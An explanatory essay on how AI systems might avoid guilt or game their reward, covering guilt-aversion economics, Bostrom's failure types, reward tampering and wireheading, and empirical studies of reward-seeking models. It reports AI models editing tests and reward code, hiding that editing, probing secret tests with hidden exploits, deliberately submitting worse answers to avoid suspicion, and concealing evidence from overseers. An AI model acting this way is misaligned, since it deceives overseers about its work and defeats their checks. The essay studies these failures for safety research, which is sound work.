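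That could be plain selfishness. But Konow then asked the same people to divide money between two strangers whose credits matched those of the original pair. They had nothing to gain this time, yet they still gave more to the stranger with the higher credit. People in a control group, who hadn't first divided money for themselves, split it equally. Some of the original participants seem to have come to believe the principle that justified their own share. Spiekermann mentions that they may instead have identified with the stranger who resembled them.

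This route is particularly hard for a designer to detect, because the conscience module still works, the AI still reads every complaint, and it can honestly report that it feels no guilt. To notice the change, an overseer would have to compare the AI's present standard with its original one.

Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that something similar happens in the experiments on ignorance. Some participants may believe that fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain it would help, so by their own standard not knowing excuses them. Such participants aren't trying to escape a standard they accept, but the stranger still ends up with less.

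### Lowering what the other person expects

Economists have a formula for guilt that shows how somebody might reduce it by managing expectations. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Guilt in Games* (2007), one person lets another down when the other gets less than he expected before the game started. If the game has two players, Ann and Bob, the amount by which Bob is worse off than he expected is

D = max(0, what Bob expected − what Bob got)

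Ann's guilt counts only the part she could have prevented:

G = D − the smallest D that Ann could have brought about

She then chooses what to do by the expected value of

u = m − θ × G

where m is the money she ends up with and θ measures how sensitive she is to guilt.

Suppose Ann can pay Bob either 10 or 4, and Bob expects 10. If she pays 4, she keeps the other 6, but Bob gets 6 less than he expected. She could have avoided this shortfall by paying 10, so G is 6. If θ is 2, paying 4 is worth 6 − 2 × 6 = −6 to her and paying 10 is worth 0, so she pays 10.

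Suppose that Ann warns Bob before the game starts that he will get only 4, and he believes her. When she pays him 4, he gets what he expected, so D and G are both zero and Ann's utility is 6. The warning has removed her guilt, but Bob is still 6 worse off than if she had paid him in full.

The formula uses Bob's expectation from before the game, so a warning that Ann gives as a move within the game doesn't reduce her guilt. To block this trick, a designer could therefore fix the expectation at an early date, such as the day the tenant signed the lease. The AI could still warn people before they signed.

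There is some evidence that people will pay to keep others from expecting anything. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered to let them leave with $9 instead, without the stranger ever hearing about the game. About a third took the $9. They could have kept $10 by staying and giving nothing, or kept $9 and given the stranger $1. When the stranger wasn't going to find out about the game even if they stayed, almost nobody paid to leave.

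Evidence for the formula itself is weaker. People who think that others expect a lot from them tend to be more generous, but this may be because generous people assume that everyone expects generosity. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) dealt with this by telling participants what their partners really expected, and found little or no connection between those expectations and the participants' generosity. Expectations may matter more when somebody has created them by making a promise. The formula is best read as an exact description of one possible kind of guilt, which a designer could program into a machine whether or not people have it.

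Guilt of this kind can do a lot of good. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider games without chance events in which guilt follows the formula. They prove that if the players are sensitive enough to guilt, an outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it, whenever every alternative would leave at least one player with less money.

When outcomes depend on chance, avoiding guilt can harm even the person it is supposed to protect. In one of their examples, Ann chooses between a safe option that gives Bob $5 and a risky one that gives him $0 or $12 with equal probability. Her own payment is the same either way. Bob expects her to take the risk, so he expects $6 on average. If she does, she has an even chance of letting him down by $6, which averages to $3. If she chooses the safe option, she lets him down by $1 for certain. She chooses the safe option to reduce her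 guilt, and Bob gets $1 less on average. A guilt-avoiding AI might be similarly reluctant to take risks that the people it serves would want it to take.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define guilt from blame, which depends on how much the victim thinks somebody meant to let her down. Suppose Cleo has $2 that Ann and Bob could each steal, and she would see only that the money was gone. With a θ of 1.5, ordinary guilt makes stealing worth 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1 to a lone thief, so neither steals. If Cleo would suspect each of them equally, guilt from blame makes stealing worth 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it is worthwhile. An AI with this kind of conscience could avoid guilt by hiding the evidence of what it did.

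Some people do hide how little they share, but the effect is small. Spiekermann reports a study by Ockenfels and Werner, who asked 701 members of the public, through a German newspaper's website, how they would share either €1,000 or €3,000 with another person. When the other person would learn which amount they had, 2.6% of them would have given exactly €500 out of €3,000. When the other person wouldn't learn it, 7.6% would have done so, which would make it look as if they had split €1,000 equally.

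### Offering relief without the good deed

The evidence so far shows that people sometimes take the shortcuts, but not whether those who behave well do so to avoid feeling bad or because they want the other person to be better off. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades trying to find out. His experiments concern what philosophers call ultimate desires, which is another name for final goals.

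In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that his method is to change whether helping is the most effective way to reach a particular goal. If people help to stop feeling distressed, they should help less when they can end the distress more easily by leaving. If they want to end the other person's suffering, leaving does not achieve that.

In a 1981 experiment, Batson and his colleagues had students watch what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was actually a recording of an actress. After two rounds, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether they would take her place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. The researchers also varied how much empathy the students felt, by showing them a questionnaire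 in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different.

Among students who had little in common with Elaine, 64% offered to take her place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 18% did when they could leave. Among those who resembled her, the figures were 82% and 91%. Making escape easy reduced helping only in the first group. Each percentage comes from 11 people, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, several other experiments with different ways of escaping and different people in need produced the same pattern. However, when Batson's team described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", many empathetic students left too.

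Leaving the room ends distress, but it might not end guilt. Batson and Shaw (1991) acknowledge that even people who gave up their places in a rescue craft may have acted to escape the guilt and shame of letting others die. To test for this motive, Batson's team gave some participants an excuse for not helping, such as telling them that most people before them had refused. If empathetic people were helping to avoid guilt, a good excuse should have made them help less. It made little difference to them, though it reduced helping among people who felt little empathy.

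The team also tested whether people help because they fear what others will think. Participants read notes from Janet, a lonely student, and could then offer to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused, and others that nobody would know. In both groups, those who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time.

Critics have pointed out that Batson's argument from the easy-escape experiments depends on assuming that people who leave expect to stop feeling bad, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "out of sight, out of mind" assumption. Someone who feels strong empathy for Elaine may expect to lie awake thinking about her. Leaving would then bring no relief, so even a person who wanted only relief would have to help.

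In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tried to close this gap by telling some participants that a training procedure would soon erase their memory of the person in need. Empathetic participants still helped. This is about as close as an experiment on people can come to offering to remove the conscience module, but it works only if the participants believed what they were told.

No series of experiments can rule out every selfish motive, since a critic can always suggest another. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue that egoism can still explain Batson's results. May (2011) replies in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* that one of their strongest supposedly egoistic explanations fails. Batson's results are good evidence against the motives he tested. They also fit reasonably well with the experiments on ignorance, because Dana, Weber and Kuang's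 participants knew nothing about the stranger whose money was at stake, while Batson's empathetic participants had a reason to care about Elaine or Janet.

A designer can use the same test on an agent that seems to behave well out of guilt. The designer offers to relieve its guilt whether or not it does the good deed, makes sure it believes the offer, and sees whether it does the deed anyway. If the landlord's AI could easily relieve its guilt without repairing the boiler but repaired it anyway, avoiding guilt could not be its only goal. It might have repaired the boiler for some other reason, such as wanting to pass the test. With a language model, the designer would first have to establish that it has any guilt-like state to relieve.

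### Why somebody who cares would keep a conscience

*Guilt*, a forum essay by the blogger Yvain, tells the story of Mr Dewey, a lawyer with a small angel on his shoulder. Whenever he does something wrong, she shocks him with a cattle prod. He hates it and can't work out how to get rid of her. But clients can see the angel, so they trust him not to swindle them, and his practice does well. Yvain theorises that guilt evolved because it assures other people that we will suffer if we cheat them.

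On this theory, even a selfish agent may have a reason to keep its conscience if others can see it and would stop dealing with an agent that lacked one. That reason is fragile because a conscience can be faked. Mr Dewey's rival glues a plastic angel to her shoulder and her business improves too, until Mr Dewey gives clients a more convincing sign by whipping himself in public for overcharging someone. An AI that could remove its conscience and display a convincing imitation would keep its clients' trust without receiving the shocks.

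A parent who loves his children has a better reason. He might be offered a drug that would stop him ever feeling guilty about neglecting them. He now forgets to collect them from school about once a year and feels terrible each time. Without guilt, he expects to forget five times a year. If his final goal were to avoid guilt, he would take the drug. But his final goal is his children's welfare, so he refuses it because they would be left waiting four more times a year.

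Both choices follow from the same rule. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. The father can foresee that without guilt he might gradually come to care less about his children. That would be a bad result by the standard of what he cares about now, so he protects the feeling that helps prevent it.

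The guilt-avoiding AI also has a reason to preserve its final goal, but that goal is to be free of guilt. It can remove its conscience module and still keep that goal.

Bostrom says his argument applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. A caring agent might therefore give up guilt that did no good. Yvain mentions disaster survivors who feel guilty about deaths they couldn't have prevented. A father with this kind of guilt could want treatment for it and still love his children just as much. He might also value having a conscience for its own sake, since Bostrom allows that an agent can have final goals about its own goals. He would then have a reason to keep his conscience even if it didn't affect his behaviour.

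If he had no such goal and would look after his children equally well without guilt, he would have no reason to keep suffering. But he might be wrong about how well he would behave. After taking the drug, he might start forgetting the children and no longer feel the guilt that used to make him notice. A father who understood this would want good evidence before taking it, and someone else to check on him afterwards.

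## Classify the failure

We classify a failure to find out which part of the system to change. If a landlord's AI never has a broken boiler repaired, it may have deleted its conscience module, stopped opening the tenants' messages, or faithfully followed a standard of what tenants deserve that its designer set too low. The tenants can't tell which, because their flats are equally cold in each case. But locking the module against deletion won't help if the AI has stopped opening messages.

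### Bostrom's scheme

Bostrom first classifies failures by severity, calling a failure malignant if it causes an existential catastrophe and benign if it doesn't. A project that runs out of money has failed benignly. An AI that lets a hundred tenants freeze to death has also failed benignly, because people could still switch it off, find the fault and build a better one. Benign failures can happen any number of times, but a malignant one can happen at most once because it leaves nobody able to try again.

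A malignant failure also requires the designers to get a lot right, since a weak machine can't do that much damage. In *Superintelligence 12*, Grace compares two mistakes with a GPS. If you type in the wrong address, you get good directions to the wrong place, and a mistake in an AI's final goal is like this. If you connect the wires wrongly, you probably get no directions at all.

Bostrom then divides malignant failures into perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime. Mind crime is harm to minds inside the AI's own computation. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as the mistreatment of "morally relevant computational processes".

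He lists both the reward goal and the conscience goal under perverse instantiation. He then uses the seized reward signal again to introduce infrastructure profusion, because the AI would gather resources without limit to protect the signal. In his IEET essay, Danaher discusses the reward goal only under infrastructure profusion, which he calls "essentially just a specific form of perverse instantiation".

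Bostrom can use both labels for one AI because perverse instantiation describes how the AI meets its goal, while infrastructure profusion describes what it does to everything else along the way. Either can happen without the other. An AI that deletes its conscience and then shuts itself down has met its goal perversely and built nothing. In Bostrom's Riemann example, the AI delivers exactly the proof or disproof that people asked for, and all the harm comes from the computers it built to find it. Danaher's definition excludes that case. The distinction matters to a designer because the goal in the Riemann example needed a limit on resources, and no rewording of "settle the Riemann hypothesis" would have helped.

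The two failures do have a common cause, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in a comment that came up in Grace's group. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The objective of the landlord's AI includes guilt but not the temperature of the flats.

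### Mind crime

An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in so much detail that the simulations were conscious. It could experiment on them and delete them when it had learned enough. Bostrom thinks this could be equivalent to genocide, with more victims than any genocide in history. An AI might also threaten to mistreat simulated people to blackmail someone outside the simulation. Bostrom doesn't claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much would depend on what their lives were like.

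Mind crime could accompany either goal. A reward-seeking AI has good reason to predict whether its overseers will catch it, and its best method might be to simulate them. Overseers who watched only its outward behaviour would see nothing wrong. With the conscience goal, the AI itself may be a mind that suffers if the module produces real feelings of guilt, and a designer who set the guilt too high would be mistreating it. The Forum's definition is wide enough to cover this mistreatment, but Bostrom is discussing mind crime committed by the AI rather than by its designer.

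A reader in Grace's group thought mind crime was not a malignant failure, because it doesn't stop actual humans from going about their lives and could easily happen twice. This objection is strongest against Grace's summary, in which malignant failure means human extinction. Bostrom's definition is broader and includes any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have valued. By that definition, a future filled for ever with suffering simulations might be a malignant failure, but a week-long episode would not.

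Another reader discussed an imaginary AI that works perfectly, except that its programmers' negative feedback made it suffer unbearably while it was growing up, and the people it imagined were real and died when it stopped imagining them. Those people outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by a thousand to one. The reader still called this a qualified success, arguing that the benefits would far outweigh the harm, provided that the AI stops creating such people once it is mature enough to see that doing so is wrong by its own values. Danaher ranks mind crime below the other two types without giving a reason, but he also says it could be as bad as a moral catastrophe in the real world.

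The reader who doubted that mind crime was malignant was right about the definition, and perverse instantiation need not be malignant either. Weak systems often satisfy their goals in unintended ways without causing an existential catastrophe. It is better for a designer to judge a failure's severity separately from its type.

One reader proposed a longer list, which combines perverse instantiation with infrastructure profusion and adds failures that Bostrom leaves out here. In "value drift", changes to the AI's code stop it from doing what people asked. In "partial instantiation", some of what they asked for is impossible, and the AI does the rest with lopsided results. An AI that deletes its conscience changes its own code, but this isn't value drift, because the AI is still doing exactly what its goal requires.

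### Reward hacking and its sources

Machine-learning researchers usually begin with the reward and ask how an agent came to score well without doing the task. Dario Amodei and colleagues helped to establish the term "reward hacking" for this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and described several sources of it:

- **Partially observed goals.** The agent sees only part of what matters. A cleaning robot that loses reward for every mess it sees can close its eyes.
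- **Goodhart's law.** A measure that used to track success stops doing so once an agent optimises it.
- **Feedback loops.** A score feeds on itself, as when a website shows an advertisement more often because people click on it, and they click on it because they see it so often.
- **Environmental embedding.** In the theory of reinforcement learning, reward simply arrives from the environment. In reality some physical device has to compute it, and an agent may be able to reach that device. A board-game player could tamper with the sensor that counts its score.

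Seizing the reward signal belongs under environmental embedding. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about set-ups where a person supplies the reward, because the agent might then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They contrasted this with a broken ad-placement system, which its owners can replace after losing some revenue.

These sources describe the cause of a failure in more detail than Bostrom's labels do, but the sources overlap. For example, a robot that tapes a photograph over its lens exploits both its partial view of the room and its access to its own camera.

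The term also covers failures that need very different repairs. GenProg, an evolutionary program for fixing bugs, had to stop a list from containing sorting errors, and did so by cutting the list short. That task needed a better test. In another task, a test compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a file. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. This test might have been good enough if GenProg had been unable to delete the file.

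### Tampering with the reward process

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) separate these cases by distinguishing the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. Sensors collect information about the world, and a program turns it into a number, which is the observed reward. A user may occasionally correct the program. An agent can interfere with the sensors, the program or the user.

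Their running example is a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the program starts with these values swapped. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them. But the agent can also switch either value between 1 and −1 by standing on a particular tile.

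The agent gets the most reward by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues call changing the values in this way reward function tampering. They divide it into wireheading, in which the agent changes the program or its output, and feedback tampering, in which it interferes with how people train or update the program. An agent that never touches the tiles but detours around the user to keep earning reward for rocks is also tampering, because the designers were relying on it not to avoid the correction.

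In input tampering, the program is sound but receives false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. In another version of the grid world, the agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera. Turning the camera also changes what the program receives, but the designers expected that, so it doesn't count as tampering.

A designer can test a suspect reward program by running it on any input and checking the number it returns. Testing the link between the world and the camera is harder, because the designer has to put the world into the right state.

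Everitt and colleagues initially exclude "gaming" from reward tampering. An agent games a reward function if the function gives high reward to the wrong situations and the agent creates them. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game in 2016 learned to circle three targets for points instead of finishing the race. But later in the paper, they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". The border between gaming and tampering is also unclear in practice, because somebody has to decide which part of the world is the reward function. In the grid world, the agent just walks onto a tile, and this is tampering only because the designers regard the number on that tile as part of their instructions.

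Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, use a wider category, tampering. An agent tampers if it interferes with whatever represents or communicates its intended objective and then pursues the corrupted objective. They include agents that stop people from switching them off, though they admit that tampering is tricky to define precisely. They also include agents that influence people. For example, a personal assistant could get its user hooked on games, because the user's wishes would then be easier to predict and satisfy, and its ratings would go up.

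REALab, their simulated world, also shows why a designer should ask how long the effect of tampering lasts. It stores reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the correct reward is 1, so the simulator puts the other block at position 1. If the agent pushes that block to position 5, it reads a reward of 5, but the simulator puts the block back at its next update. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −4, the simulator keeps placing the other block as if the base were still at 0, so the agent reads 5 every time it has earned 1.

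An agent can tamper like this only if it has access to its reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from the idea of an embedded agent, which has no clear separation from its environment and no clear input and output channels. Embedding can be partial. For example, an AI might be able to choose which messages it reads but not to rewrite its conscience module. Its designer can then ignore the risk of the AI deleting the module and concentrate on the messages.

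### What counts as wireheading?

Bostrom, Everitt and Aslanides all write about wireheading, but they don't mean quite the same thing by it. From narrow to wide, the main uses are:

- **The signal.** The forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology* keeps the word for an agent that directly tampers with the reward signal going into its learning algorithm, for instance by setting the reward register. Changing the program that computes the reward is a separate failure.
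- **The signal or the program.** Everitt and colleagues include both.
- **The sensors as well.** Aslanides describes wireheading as taking control of the reward signal, the sensors or both.
- **Agents without reward.** In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard extends the idea to agents that have no reward signal but could deceive themselves with a delusion box.

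Bostrom uses the word "wireheading" for an AI that seizes its reward signal, but his remark that a digital mind can set its inner state directly applies equally well to an AI that deletes its conscience.

Everitt and Hutter make another distinction in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An agent wireheads "directly" if it deludes itself to score well on a utility function. They treat shifting the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy as a separate case. The robot that persuades its owner to say that dust is fine is an example of this second case, and its camera may be working perfectly.

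*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. By this definition, a language model that marked its own work and received the mark as reward could wirehead just by marking generously. The paper treats wireheading as a separate category because preventing it requires a design in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. A more carefully worded marking scheme wouldn't be enough. But the definition combines computing the reward with observing it, and Everitt and colleagues separate the two because a designer has to protect different things in each case.

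Whether an AI is wireheading depends partly on what its designer wanted, as the title of Stuart Armstrong's 2019 forum post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, suggests. If the designer wanted a large number in a register, an AI that wrote one there would be doing its job. Once the designer has said what the number is for, any remaining disagreement is usually about the word. The claim that a system "can't wirehead" can mean different things, so it helps to ask which meaning the speaker has in mind. A robot with a securely locked reward register can't wirehead in the narrowest sense, but it may still be able to fool its camera by putting a photograph over the lens.

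### Wrongly specified or wrongly learned

Bostrom assumes in his examples that the AI has exactly the goal its designers wrote down, but a trained system might have a different one. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished outer alignment, which concerns whether the training process is aimed at the right thing, from inner alignment, which concerns what the resulting model pursues. Everitt and colleagues mention this distinction but deal only with outer alignment.

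Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program but instead edits the tests so that they pass. Its trainers may have specified the wrong reward, giving full marks for edited tests. Or they may have rewarded only genuine fixes, and the agent still learned to care about passing the tests, because in training the two always went together. In that case a designer could inspect the reward program and find nothing wrong with it.

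The same distinction affects how to interpret tampering. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* warns that changing a reward function is not the same as changing the agent's final goal, because the agent may never have adopted the reward function as its goal. If an agent rewrote its reward function only to protect its goal from further training, a designer who assumed it was seeking high reward would wrongly predict what it would do next.

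### Five cases compared

The table applies these schemes to five cases. It treats guilt as negative reward and smiles as a source of reward, because the machine-learning schemes would not otherwise apply to those cases. It also assumes that the tests determine the coding agent's reward.

| Case | Bostrom's type | Source of reward hacking | Part tampered with | Narrowest use of "wireheading" that fits | Goal wrongly specified or learned |
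|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI overwrites its reward register | Perverse instantiation, then infrastructure profusion | Environmental embedding | Output of the reward function | The signal | Specified |
| AI deletes its conscience module | Perverse instantiation | Environmental embedding | Reward function | The program | Specified |
| AI stops opening messages about harm | Perverse instantiation | Partially observed goal | Inputs, or none | The sensors, at a stretch | Specified |
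| AI paralyses faces into smiles | Perverse instantiation | Goodhart's law | None, or inputs | None | Specified |
| Coding agent edits its tests | Benign; perverse instantiation if passing was its goal | Environmental embedding | Reward function | The program | Could be either |

Bostrom puts the first four cases under one heading, although a designer would have to change something different in each. But his scheme covers what happens to the rest of the world, which the machine-learning schemes leave out. The label "environmental embedding" applies equally to an agent that overwrites a register and sits idle and to one that goes on to take over the power supply. The table lists infrastructure profusion only for the seized reward because Bostrom doesn't follow the conscience case any further, but an AI that wanted to keep running without guilt could have the same reason to gather resources.

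The unopened messages are hard to classify because an AI has to ignore some of its messages. Everitt and colleagues count a change in the inputs as tampering only if it goes beyond what the designers intended to allow. If nobody decided in advance which messages the landlord's AI had to read, nobody can say whether leaving these unopened was tampering.

How to classify the forced smiles depends on why the designer asked for smiles. If smiles were all the designer wanted, the AI has tampered with nothing, and the designer asked for the wrong thing. If a camera counted smiles as evidence of happiness, paralysing people's faces means that smiles no longer indicate happiness. This is input tampering, even though the camera records every face accurately.

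The coding agent least resembles Bostrom's examples and most resembles systems in use today. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that continues to receive reward while it works. A coding agent at a customer's office may receive none, so it has no reward function to tamper with. The customer still gets broken software and a report that every test passed. Sometimes, though, the test was wrong and the agent was right to edit it, so before choosing a label the designer has to check the test and whether the agent had permission to change it.

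## Test whether a trained system has such a goal

A developer who trains a language model can't choose its final goal the way Bostrom could for his imaginary AIs, because different goals can earn the same reward. If a coding agent gets full marks for passing good tests, its final goal might be to write programs that work, to pass tests, or to please whoever marks its work. It might also have useful habits but no real goal.

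People who say that a model "hacked its reward" may mean that it exploited a flawed test, that it altered the mechanism that sets its reward, or that it values reward for its own sake, as Bostrom's AI does. A log can record an exploit or an alteration, but neither would prove that the model values reward.

A reader's comment under *Physics of RL*, a forum post about what reinforcement learning selects for, gives an extreme example. A user who wants to be healthier builds a powerful agent and rewards it based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. One possible agent wipes out humanity and sets its own reward signal to infinity. Another leaves the signal alone, but forces the user to exercise for ever on pain of death and stops anybody from switching it off or changing its goals. The second agent is as ruthless as the first and plans as far ahead, but its goal is to increase steps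 and heartbeats rather than reward.

### Being trained on reward is not wanting it

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that people misunderstand what reward does in training. A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model. When an action receives a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. This can happen even if the model doesn't have reward as a goal or represent it at all.

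Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats an example from Turner's essay. A robot might acquire the rule that if its vision system detects rubbish near the centre of its view, it should run a certain grabbing routine. Reward may have produced this rule, but the rule is about rubbish and a routine, not reward.

Training can strengthen only what the robot does, so a robot that never seizes its reward signal during training is never rewarded for seizing it. A cleverer robot might later work out that it could seize the signal and get an enormous reward. It would still judge that plan by the goals it already had, and if it wanted the floor clear of rubbish, putting a large number in a register would not help. Ring and Orseau's agents behave differently because their designers built them to choose whichever action has the highest expected reward.

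Turner's argument establishes that training on reward need not produce a model whose goal is reward, but it doesn't rule out that it can. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits biases in reward models (learned programs that score a model's answers) and conceals this. It replicates a model that four human teams had investigated in an auditing game. The developers deliberately gave it this objective, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces one, but it is useful for checking whether a test can detect such an objective.

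The argument is also weaker for a language model than for a robot that starts out knowing nothing. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that the AI that drove its racing boat in circles for points had no concept of a reward model, so it can't have been trying to satisfy one. A language model has usually learned a lot about reinforcement learning from its training text before its own reinforcement learning starts, so it can think about how somebody will mark its answer. If doing so earns it higher marks, training will strengthen the habit, just as it strengthened the robot's grabbing.

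### Which motives does training select for?

Later writers therefore ask when training would favour thinking about reward over other patterns of thought. They start from the idea that patterns of thought that go along with high reward gain influence over the model's behaviour. Reward-seeking, a trained model's disposition to choose actions because it expects them to be rewarded, has an obvious advantage, since a model clever enough to work out what earns reward can score well on almost any task. But a model that has memorised a good action for every situation in its training can do so too.

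*Physics of RL* compares the two in a toy model. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, s_R its average score when it does, and s_L its average score when it relies on skills specific to the task. Without the complications that the post adds, p changes roughly like this:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful variant spreads through a population. It implies that the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln[p/(1 − p)], rises at the rate s_R − s_L, so reward-seeking spreads only while it scores better than the task-specific skill.

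Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts, a log-odds of about −4.6. If the difference in score adds up to 1 before the ordinary skill catches up, the log-odds rises to −3.6, and the model reasons about reward in just under 3% of attempts. Now suppose it trains for the same time in each of 101 environments, and 5% of the strengthening in each environment carries over to every other. If ordinary skills don't carry over at all, the habit of thinking about reward grows six times as fast while its advantage lasts just as long. The log-odds then rises by 6, and the model reasons about reward in about 80% of attempts.

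The post simulates a fuller version in which both kinds of skill improve with practice and some environments resemble each other more than others. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot. Reward-seeking can also win from an equal start if it improves faster than the alternative. These results depend on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic. One is that a model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at doing the same task while thinking about it.

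A commenter objected that the toy model ignores the drawbacks of reasoning about reward. If this reasoning helps only when the system already has the skill for the task, training is unlikely to add it instead of improving the skill. The commenter also noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. This seems right, and it limits what we can predict from the toy model. Varied training should favour whatever carries over between tasks, which could be thinking about the grader, careful reading, or an ordinary wish to do what the user asked.

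*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by Teun van der Weij at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replaces the toy model with a formal framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and the team tested it on real training pipelines. It predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computing power over more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so they may be encouraging reward-seeking without intending to. How much they encourage it in a particular training run depends on how well rival strategies work across environments, which has to be measured.

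### Will a model change its own mark?

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned simple forms of gaming would go on to alter its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattering the user's political views and going on to altering a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. Then they gave it a task it hadn't been trained on, where it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

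The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700. In seven of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model given only ordinary helpfulness training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. Training the first model not to game the early tasks made it edit its reward less often but didn't stop it.

The experiment is evidence that learning small tricks can generalise to tampering with the reward itself. But the rate was very low, and the researchers had given the model access to the reward code. A model that had learned to edit any file that kept it from finishing a task might also have edited this one, without having reward as a final goal.

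*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* made changing the mark as easy as possible. David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in a sentence. They used three set-ups:

- In the control set-up, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward, and the model gave itself no mark.
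- In the "honest" set-up, the model marked its own answer, but the outside measure still determined the reward.
- In the self-grading set-up, the model's own mark was its reward.

In the self-grading set-up, cheating involves no delay and no risk of failure, so an agent that maximised reward would give itself full marks every time, whatever its discount factor.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. The average mark exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grading set-up and by about 0.55 in the honest one, so control over the reward explains about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. The rest looks like ordinary overconfidence, though part of it may come from how accuracy was measured. Africa and Ting used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different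 words gets a poor score.

Models inflated their marks less on clearer tasks. On film reviews, self-graded marks exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its marks for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can inflate its marks while still doing the task.

Turner's account explains these results. Each time a model happened to write down a high mark, the algorithm strengthened whatever had produced it. After 500 rounds, the model could have learned to write a high mark after every answer as mechanically as the robot learned to grab rubbish. The experiment is good evidence that developers shouldn't let a model's own mark determine its reward, but it doesn't show what the model's goal was.

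### Signs that models think about the grader

Larger models give more direct evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several recent examples from other developers and evaluators. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model clearly exploited a test, but this doesn't show why it tried to pass.

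An example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos is harder to explain as a habit. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model has reason to worsen its own answer only if it is thinking about who will look at it.

Some of this thinking never appears in words. Using a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. Researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 represented easy-to-exploit environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and that this difference grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and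 its training reward fell, so it must have been using that representation to earn reward.

A model can be aware of a grader and still behave well, or ignore the grader. The table here lists Meinke's examples, which separate what a model does from why it does it.

| | Behaves as the designers intended | Earns reward in a way they didn't intend |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason about reward | Solves a coding task as asked | Drives a racing boat in circles for points |
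| Reasons about reward | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably catch it cheating | Rigs the tests because it expects to score higher that way |

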